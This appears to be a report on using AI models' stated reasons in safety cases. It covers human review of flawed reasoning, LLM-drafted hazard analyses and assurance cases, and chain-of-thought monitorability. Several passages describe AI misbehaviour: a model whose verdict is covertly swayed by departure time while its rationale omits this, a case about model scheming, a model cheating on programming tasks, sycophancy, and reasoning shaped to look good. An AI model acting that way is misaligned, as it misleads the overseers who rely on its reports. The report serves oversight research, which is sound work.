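| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Some readers reported errors in intact reasoning, so removing a step raised the rate of reported errors by only 24 points. The increase may have been small partly because the question asked about a "factual or logical error", and a reader could notice a gap without thinking of it as an error.

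The omission in the landing-gear paragraph would be even harder to catch. Park and colleagues' readers could find the gap by comparing the reasoning with the picture and the description, but a reviewer who compared the paragraph with the mechanic's report would not learn that the departure time mattered.

Confident phrases in the reasons, such as "without doubt", cut the odds that a reader would report an error by nearly 40% compared with neutral wording. They did not measurably change how much readers trusted the system or agreed with it, so an airline that surveyed its reviewers about their trust in the model would not learn that they had begun to check less carefully.

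Park and colleagues found that people's trust in a model correlated closely with their agreement with its verdict (0.82). They argue that people trust a model when they agree with it, regardless of flaws in its reasoning. But contradictions and invented details lowered trust by about a point, so readers did not ignore flaws altogether. A second model would not easily catch the flaws that readers missed, because the models that Park and colleagues tested on the same material were also much worse at detecting omissions than other errors.

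Longer reasoning gives a reviewer more to check. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people who looked for errors in chains of thought complained that the text was long and repetitive. Some concentrated on the initial plan, and others on key assumptions or results. They also searched the web or relied on what they already knew.

### Engineers who start from a model's analysis

Safety engineers often have to review a list of ways in which a system could fail, which is harder than judging one answer because the list may be incomplete. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, offers a mathematical model of what happens when an AI drafts such a list and an engineer reviews it. The model includes four effects:

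- The draft influences what the engineer thinks of as a hazard.
- Checking the draft takes time away from looking for hazards that are not in it.
- The engineer loses confidence in hazards that the AI did not list.
- Managers see a draft appear in minutes and shorten the schedule.

Each effect reduces the engineer's chance of adding a hazard that the AI missed. If the AI finds a share *a* of all hazards and the engineer working alone would find a share *h*, together they find

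$$Q = a + (1-a)\,h\,f\,s\,r\,t$$

The factors *f*, *s*, *r* and *t* stand for the four effects in the order listed. Siddique sets them at 0.8, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6, with *a* at 0.65 and *h* at 0.85. The result is 0.68, so an engineer who would have found 85% of the hazards alone finds 68%.

Siddique acknowledges that nobody has measured these values in safety engineering, calls them illustrative and asks for experiments to estimate them. The paper therefore shows how AI assistance could make a hazard analysis worse, but provides no evidence that it does.

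Siddique also calculates the share of hazards found under three other ways of working. It is 88% if the engineers and the AI work separately and then combine their lists, 84% if the AI only helps with formatting and cross-references, and 90% if the engineers finish an analysis first and the AI then looks for gaps.

The advice to let the engineer go first is sensible, but these figures are not comparable. The 88% figure assumes three engineers. With only one, the same formula gives 84%, slightly less than the engineer would find alone. The 90% figure assumes that the engineer has as much time as before, although Siddique writes that schedule pressure applies here too. If managers cut the time by the same 40% as in the first arrangement, the result falls to about 67%. On the model's assumptions, going first helps only if the engineer keeps enough time to do the analysis properly.

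Siddique relies on other work for measurements. In a field experiment with 758 consultants, those who used AI did 19 percentage points worse on a task beyond the AI's abilities. This result supports the general worry, but the participants were not safety engineers and the AI is now several years old.

Siddique points out that two hazard tables can look the same even if one engineer worked independently and the other accepted an AI's draft. An assessor therefore has to ask how the engineers worked and who wrote the first version of each part. This practical point does not depend on Siddique's numbers.

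### Models that write or review assurance cases

Some researchers propose using language models to work on the assurance case itself. Graydon and Lehman (2025) of NASA surveyed these proposals in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* and found 14 works. Seven proposed using models to write arguments or parts of them, six to suggest defeaters, and four to translate parts of an argument into a formal language. Some proposed more than one use.

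Only eight of the 14 described a study of whether the idea worked. Some tested a model's knowledge of the notation, such as how many kinds of element it has, although the answers are in manuals on the web. Others checked whether a model could reproduce human-written text, such as a fragment of a published argument. The published examples were older than the models' training data, so a model may have memorized them. They were also small academic examples that lacked most of what a real certification requires. Graydon and Lehman conclude that there was no evidence of an ability that extends to full safety arguments in any field.

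The survey dates from May 2025, so its poor assessment of the models may be out of date, but its objection about people still applies. When a model writes the argument, engineers supervise the model instead of working out the argument themselves, and nobody knows how well they do this. Graydon and Lehman regard the thinking as the hard part of an assurance case, and warn that automation could make it harder to do well and more tempting to cut short. They also suggest comparing the models with engineers who have a good checklist, not only with engineers who have no help.

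#### A test of models as reviewers

In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash review four assurance cases written in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The cases covered a drug infusion pump, a messaging server, a lane management system and part of a self-driving car. Each review applied one of four criteria from the GSN standard, such as whether the argument is well formed or whether a defeater undermines it. The models produced 960 reviews across three styles of prompt, with five runs of each.

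Two of the researchers agreed on guidelines after scoring a sample, and one of them then scored all 960 reviews for informativeness, coherence and usefulness, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). DeepSeek-R1 did best. With step-by-step instructions and a worked example, its reviews averaged about 1.2 for informativeness but 2.7 for usefulness, compared with 1.5 and 3.6 for Gemini. The models explained their findings well, but the findings were often of limited use to anyone trying to improve the case.

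Gemini's review of the infusion pump safety case illustrates the problem. The case mistakenly gave two goals the same label, G3. The goal about giving too much of the drug had no evidence beneath it, while the goal about giving too little had some. Gemini wrote that both lacked evidence, explained why this mattered and suggested tests to add. Its comments on the second goal were wrong but read just as well as its comments on the first.

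Yu and colleagues had no list of the flaws a good review should find, so they could not calculate how many the models missed. The models also rated the quality of the cases, and their ratings agreed with one another about as often as they would by chance. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. Such low values are partly to be expected because most of the ratings were close together. Even so, a manufacturer could get a different rating by switching models, with a clear explanation each time.

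Nobody tested whether the reasons in these reviews had caused the ratings, though it would be easy to do. If a model's stated reason for a low rating is that a goal lacks evidence, researchers can add the evidence and see whether the rating improves.

#### Telling who wrote a case

More recent work offers some help with Siddique's question of who wrote what. In *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026) trained a neural network to distinguish assurance cases written by people from those written by GPT-4o. It achieved an F1 score of about 0.94, where 1 is perfect. They report that the two kinds of case link claims and evidence in different patterns.

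However, the model-written cases originally had no links, and the researchers had GPT-4o add them afterwards, which might explain part of the difference. Their collection also contained 217 cases by GPT-4o and only 46 by people, and this imbalance can make a high score easier to reach. Ikhwantri and Marijan say that their method does not assess quality, so a regulator could at most use it to decide which cases to read more closely.

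### Making understanding part of the case

Thorough human review takes a long time. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months (roughly four person-months in total) on a single safety case. The case argued that a Google DeepMind model was not capable enough at scheming (covertly pursuing its own aims) to cause severe harm. The reviewers read it separately, noted their concerns and then developed the three best arguments against it. People who do this work learn a great deal about the system, whereas someone who spends an afternoon approving a review written by a model may learn very little.

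*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the decision-maker's understanding should become a separate claim, with its own evidence and defeaters. A good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system, but that no longer follows if an AI can produce a coherent case.

The proposal adds two documents to a safety case. One of them, the Understanding Basis, explains why the available understanding is good enough for the decision. For example, it identifies simplifications that are not literally true and gives reasons for treating them as true enough for the purpose. It also includes a comparison of the case with outside sources and a search for facts that the writers may have left out to make the case seem coherent.

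The person who makes the decision writes the other document, a Personal Understanding Statement. It covers the safety argument, the system in its surroundings, the decision and its consequences, and the reasons for considering this decision instead of another. For each, the decision-maker has to show that they can trace the reasoning, explain it in their own words, predict the effects of a change, challenge the reasoning, and say how it might need revising.

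No one can master every detail, so decision-makers may rely on other people's understanding if they state where they do so and why it is justified. They also keep a register of what they do not understand. The airline's safety manager might write these entries:

| Item | Understood? | Does the decision depend on it? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the network represents a hydraulic leak | No | No | Record it and continue |
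| Why the manual allows five drops a minute | Only its role | Yes | Rely on the manufacturer, with reasons |
| Whether the departure time affects verdicts | No | Yes | Test it, or withhold approval |

The method includes tests that make it harder to accept a case just because it reads well. The decision-maker must defend the case without automated help in one test, and handle plausible but logically flawed AI output in another. Requiring predictions is also a good check on the feeling of understanding that Palod and colleagues' participants reported. A manager who knew the sorting system only from its paragraphs would fail this check when asked about the departure time.

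#### How the trial ran

A team of four tried the method over twelve weeks, with support from a team leader and the method's developer. They played safety experts and decision-makers at RobotCorp, a fictional maker of robots that work alongside people. RobotCorp wanted to use an AI coding agent that ran on Google's Gemini 2.5.

The team first considered whether RobotCorp could rely on DeepMind's scheming case. DeepMind had written it for Google's internal use and for severe harm, which the team took to mean more than $1 billion. RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million. The team therefore narrowed the plan from general use to product code and added controls. They eventually replaced the decision to deploy the agent with a less critical one, whether to invest in better controls and more evidence. When they compared their case with British government guidance on threats from human insiders,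 they noticed that they had not considered whether the AI might influence employees.

Barrett and colleagues devised tests for all five abilities, but nobody took them. The trial therefore shows that a team can write such tests, but not whether the tests can distinguish people who understand a case from people who have only read it. The team also had little real evidence about the new controls and did not analyse the remaining risk. They only sketched how the method might apply to a second scenario, the argument in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that advanced AI would kill everyone.

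Barrett and colleagues credit the method for the changes to RobotCorp's plan. They may be right, but no other team worked on the same scenario without the method, and careful engineers might have made the same changes anyway. The people who assessed the method had also helped to develop it. It is more telling that writing the personal statements forced team members to admit gaps in their understanding of a case they had built themselves.

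Reliance on other people will be harder to assess in a large company. A chief executive may depend on a chief technology officer, who depends on a head of research, who depends on the safety engineers. Barrett and colleagues leave open how anyone could show that relying on such a chain is justified. If the engineers had accepted a model's reasons without checking them, nobody in the chain would have the understanding that everyone above the engineers was relying on.

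To test the method, researchers could plant known flaws, including important omissions, in several safety cases and give the cases to two groups of engineers with equal time to review them. One group would review the cases as usual, and the other would also have to write personal statements and take the tests. If the second group found no more of the flaws than the first, the extra documents would lengthen the file without improving the review.

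## Uses that do not require the reasons to be causal

People can use a model's reasons to support a claim without knowing whether those reasons caused the verdict, as long as the claim does not depend on that causal link. Similarly, a mathematical proof is valid or invalid whatever led its author to write it.

### Arguments that can be checked

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that, in some applications, it does not matter how an AI system produced a decision and its explanation, as long as both pass an independent check that includes a model of the relevant policy. For example, a lender's system might refuse a loan and explain that it would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned $5,000 more. A separate program with a model of the lending policy could reject the decision if this explanation violates the policy. Plans, schedules and software need no explanation if analysis tools or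 simulators can test them directly.

The system could also write its answer as the conclusion of a proof, with its reasons as the premises. A checking program would then verify that the conclusion follows and that the premises are true. Bloomfield and Rushby expect only limited assurance from this, because nobody has assured the checking program either, and the check helps only to the extent that the two systems fail independently. A human checker has to be an expert, since a lay person could not verify an AI doctor's advice. An aerodynamic simulator used as a checking tool may also be unable to handle a design as unusual as an aircraft whose left and right sides differ.

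#### Checking the landing-gear verdict

To check its model's verdict on the leaking fitting, the airline could first use software to compare each fact in the paragraph with its source: the leak rate with the mechanic's report, the limit with the manual, and the state of the second hydraulic system with the aircraft's records. The engineers could then calculate whether these facts justify waiting three days for the next inspection.

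The figures here are invented. Each day, a slow leak has a 2% chance of becoming a fast one, and a fast leak has a 10% chance of draining the hydraulic system.

| End of day | Slow leak | Fast leak | System drained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| 2 | 96.0% | 3.8% | 0.20% |
| 3 | 94.1% | 5.3% | 0.58% |

Suppose that the second hydraulic system fails to take over once in 1,000 times, independently of the leak. The probability of losing both systems within three days is then

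$$0.00576 \times 0.001 \approx 0.0000058$$

or about six in a million. If the airline accepts ten in a million, the deferral passes. With the second system out of service, the risk would be 0.58%, and the deferral would fail by a wide margin.

The argument therefore depends on the second hydraulic system, which had no effect on the model's verdict, and not on the departure time, which did. The check supports the claim that deferring this repair meets the airline's limit, whatever led the model to recommend it.

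Passing the check does not support the claim that the model decides only on technical condition. When both deferral and immediate repair would pass, the departure time could still determine which one the model recommends. The result also depends on the 2% and 10% rates, which would have to come from maintenance records. If the same fitting leaked last month, the true rates might be higher, and a check of only the facts in the paragraph would miss this. The engineers have to decide for themselves which facts the check requires.

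If an airline put every deferral through a sound check of this kind, it could base its safety case on the check. A biased model would then mostly affect how often aircraft waited for unnecessary repairs.

#### Testing models against exact answers

The calculation above is a very small example of probabilistic model checking, where software examines every state a system can reach and computes exact probabilities. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross and Spieker, 2026) used this technique to test three language models that could be used to explain another program's decisions. The seven tasks included crossing a slippery grid, controlling the water level behind a dam and scheduling jobs before a deadline. For each task, the language models answered questions such as which action was best or whether the goal had become unreachable, and software compared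 their answers with the exact ones.

Qwen3.5 passed 85% of the tests and Gemma 4 31B passed 70%. The much smaller Gemma 3 1B passed 43%, fewer than the 51% for random answers.

Gross and Spieker tested models' knowledge of the facts needed to build an explanation, rather than grading explanations written in ordinary language. Passing is therefore necessary for a correct explanation but not sufficient. They also acknowledge that a model can pass even if its wording is not causally faithful to its own computation.

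They suggest using the results to judge how far to trust the same models where no exact answers exist. The differences in scores between tasks make this doubtful. Qwen3.5 scored 99% on the puzzle of ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, which probably appeared many times in its training data. On job scheduling, the task most like planning aircraft repairs, it scored 59%, compared with 53% for random answers.

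### Suggestions that people investigate

A doubt can be worth investigating whatever its source. If a model's output suggests that the airline's safety case ignores the effect of short turnarounds, the engineers can test this by changing the departure time in some reports. The test would be just as informative if the suggestion were a guess.

Several studies have tested how well models propose defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim. In *CoDefeater*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 claims from two assurance cases, one at a time, and asked it for defeaters. One case covered the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from its own beams, and the other covered a small drone's battery. The model fully matched more than half of the defeaters that people had recorded and missed fewer than 15%. It also proposed five reasonable new ones for the drone, including the need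 to dodge birds, which sometimes attack drones.

GPT-3.5 often failed to raise doubts about the assumptions behind a claim. For example, one claim concerned the loss of a 10 MHz signal, and the human analysts had asked whether that was the right signal to monitor, but GPT-3.5 did not.

Graydon and Lehman object that models may have memorised published examples, and this objection applies to the collider case. Memorisation would matter little to an engineer who receives a valid doubt, but the match rate may be higher than it would be on an unpublished case. Graydon and Lehman also note that some published defeaters are failure conditions, such as a loss of power, which an ordinary safety analysis should already cover. A fair test would therefore count only what the model adds to that analysis.

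Viger, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, asked the people who had built two industrial cases to assess 171 defeaters written by a model, and those people confirmed 25% as reasonable doubts or real errors. In a talk with the same title, Viger (2025) describes a further study in which eight practitioners added about 32% of the model's suggestions to their cases. In that study, people alone identified about 23% of the defeaters, and the model alone identified about 30%.

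For comparison, *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases* (Viger, Joyce and colleagues, 2025) describes how four people built the collider case in about three months. CERN's experts confirmed all the doubts the four had identified and added only a handful. The four had presumably dropped many weak ideas before the experts saw the list, so the gap between their 100% and the model's 25% exaggerates the difference in skill. The gap does show how much sorting a model's list still needs.

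Viger argues that a model's mistakes in this role create false doubt, not false confidence, and so lead to too much caution instead of danger. This is true of each suggestion, but a long list of them can still create false confidence. An engineer who has worked through 171 suggestions, about 128 of them unconfirmed, may be tired enough to believe that nothing else could be wrong.

#### Why the list is not complete

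A model's list of hazards or doubts supports the claim that engineers considered those items, but not the claim that there are no others. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) compared models from five vendors on a standard method of hazard analysis and found that their thoroughness varied more than threefold. An airline that used only one of them would not know how much the others might have added.

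Models are also better at identifying who could be hurt than at working out how the harm would happen or how serious the risk is. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on hazard analyses from the car industry. All the cases concerned a car that produces drive force when it should not. The models nearly always identified the people at risk, but the best score for describing the chain of events that leads to harm was 0.2 out of 1. Because the score compares each answer with an expert's, a different but valid account could lose marks.

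The models then had to assign each hazard a risk class under the industry's safety standard. When Wu and colleagues asked for an answer without written reasoning, the models wrongly put 14.9% of the more serious hazards into the lowest class, which calls only for ordinary quality management. When the models had to write out their reasoning first, the share rose to 41.0%. Overall accuracy improved for several models, probably because the lowest class was the most common. A company that looked only at accuracy could therefore conclude that written reasoning had helped.

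#### Deciding which suggestions are good

People who judge a model's suggestions by reading them often disagree. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, analysed how two reviewers had scored the defeaters (doubts about an assurance case) from the 2024 study. The reviewers scored what each doubt was, where it applied and the reason it mattered. They agreed least about the reasons. In the assurance case for a car's cruise control, they gave the reason the same score for 42 of 75 doubts, about as many as expected by chance.

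Rohlinger and colleagues propose software that scores defeaters automatically. The software learned from the reviewers' scores, so it predicts what reviewers would approve of. It cannot show whether a defeater is real, because that requires investigating the system.

When engineers dismiss a suggestion, they should record why. *Defeater Cards* treats this as especially important because a later reviewer can then examine the reasoning and reopen the question if an assumption no longer holds. For example, the airline might dismiss a doubt about night-time reports because its mechanics work only by day, but it would need to revisit that doubt if it added a night shift.

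### Reasons as a warning signal

Suppose the airline's model writes a chain of thought before its verdict, and the text includes the sentence "a repair would delay the departure". An engineer should look at the defect again, even though nobody knows whether that sentence affected the verdict.

Monitorability is how well a reader, called a monitor, can detect a given property of a model's behaviour from that model's written reasoning. The monitor is usually another model. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) stresses that monitorability depends on both the monitor and the model whose reasoning it reads.

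Monitorability is a weaker requirement than faithfulness because the text can leave out anything the monitor does not need. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that uses 2 × 2 = 4 during a long multiplication without writing it down. The chain of thought is then not completely faithful, but a monitor that can do that step itself can still follow it. Similarly, a monitor checking for schedule pressure needs signs of that pressure, but not an account of how the model weighed the leak rate.

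OpenAI's score for monitorability, which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) also uses, multiplies two rates:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{specificity}$$

Sensitivity is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of cases without it that the monitor does not flag. A monitor that flags everything has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so it scores 0. In Linzmayer and Elhadad's medical study, the weaker model that read gpt-oss-120b's chains of thought flagged 46% of the misled decisions and had a false-alarm rate of 5%. Its score would be 0.46 × 0.95, or about 0.44.

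#### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI built 13 evaluations of three types. In the first type, researchers change something in the task and test whether the monitor can identify why the model's behaviour changed. The second type uses problems with only a few valid solutions, which experts list in advance, and tests whether the monitor can identify which steps the model took. In the third type, the monitor predicts a measurable property of the outcome, such as whether a model cheated on a programming task.

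In almost every setting, monitors did much better when they could read the chain of thought than when they saw only the model's actions and final output. Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. But monitorability was very low on one test of sycophancy, the tendency to please the user. General monitorability is therefore poor evidence about any particular influence, so the airline would have to test for schedule pressure separately.

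For the first type of test, Guan and colleagues run each problem 30 times with the change and 30 times without it. Chance differences between the runs will often make a change seem to have an effect when it has none. In one evaluation, monitorability appeared to fall during training largely because of such cases, in which the monitor had no real influence to detect. The researchers now use some of the runs to select cases and the others to measure them.

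Results for one model do not carry over to the next. In September 2026 OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra compared with its earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI said that developers also need ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought. Training that rewards reasoning for looking good can make the chain of thought less informative, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* advises developers to avoid such training where they can.

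#### Why alarming text is better evidence

Reviewers can usually learn more from an alarming rationale than from a reassuring one. The table shows why by applying the rates of the monitor in the medical study to the earlier invented example, in which the departure time changed 80 of 1,000 verdicts. Its last column again uses the Kemeny–Oppenheim measure, treating an alarm as evidence that the verdict changed and silence as evidence that it did not.

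| Monitor's response | Moved verdicts | All verdicts | Share moved | Score as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 36.8 | 82.8 | 44% | 0.80 |
| Silence | 43.2 | 917.2 | 4.7% | 0.28 |

The probability that the departure time moved the verdict is 8% before the monitor checks the text, 44% if it raises an alarm and 4.7% if it doesn't. An alarm is more informative than its absence because the monitor rarely finds alarming text when the departure time had no effect. It finds reassuring text in most of those cases, but also in more than half of the cases where the departure time did move the verdict.

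This advantage depends on a low false-alarm rate. The airline would have to confirm that the rate is low on its own reports, since the rates from medical questions may not apply.

A false alarm wastes an engineer's time, but false reassurance could lead to the release of an unsafe aircraft. An alarm therefore supports the claim that an engineer should inspect the defect, even when the alarm is probably false. It does not show that the departure time caused the verdict, and the absence of alarms for the other 917 verdicts does not show that they are sound.

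### Legal and regulatory duties to explain

A company may hope to use a model's rationales to meet laws and standards that require explanations. Whether the rationales are enough depends on the requirement, because some require only that people can understand and use a system's output, while others require a true account of what caused that output.

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act mainly requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. A provider could therefore offer a model's stated reasons as arguments for users to check. The instructions for use must be correct as well as clear and comprehensible, so if they stated that the reasons report what caused each verdict, the provider would need evidence for that.

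Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them, such as a refusal of credit based on the output of a high-risk system. The organisation that made the decision must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The wording does not settle whether those elements are the grounds that justify the decision or the factors that produced it. On the more natural reading, an explanation that left out a decisive factor would be inadequate. The article would not cover the airline's sorting system, because aircraft maintenance is not one of the listed uses.

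Under the Act as adopted in 2024, both articles were to apply to these listed uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13, until at the latest 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

American lending rules are stricter about causes. A lender that refuses credit must give reasons that accurately describe the factors it actually considered. A well-argued explanation would not meet this requirement if the refusal depended on something else, and the lender could find that out only by testing its system.

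European aviation guidance, which is not law, also leans towards a causal account. In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency describes explainability as giving people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an application produces its results. The landing-gear paragraph is understandable and relevant, but it is not reliable information about how the model reached its verdict. The level of detail and the timing should suit the person receiving the explanation, so a pilot may need much less detail than an accident investigator.

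In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's safety assessment principles require a safety case to be accurate, objective and demonstrably complete for its purpose. This applies to the whole case, whoever or whatever wrote it. An operator could include a model's argument after checking its facts and steps. If the case also said that the argument shows why the model decided as it did, that claim would have to be accurate too.

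Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) is non-binding advice written for the nuclear regulator. It warns that opaque decision-making makes hazard analysis very difficult, and recommends examining the whole system around an AI component before the component itself. It also says that human operators may have to act as "intelligent supervisors" who can diagnose an AI system's faults as they emerge. To do this, they need information about what is causing the system's behaviour, which a good justification of its latest output may not provide.
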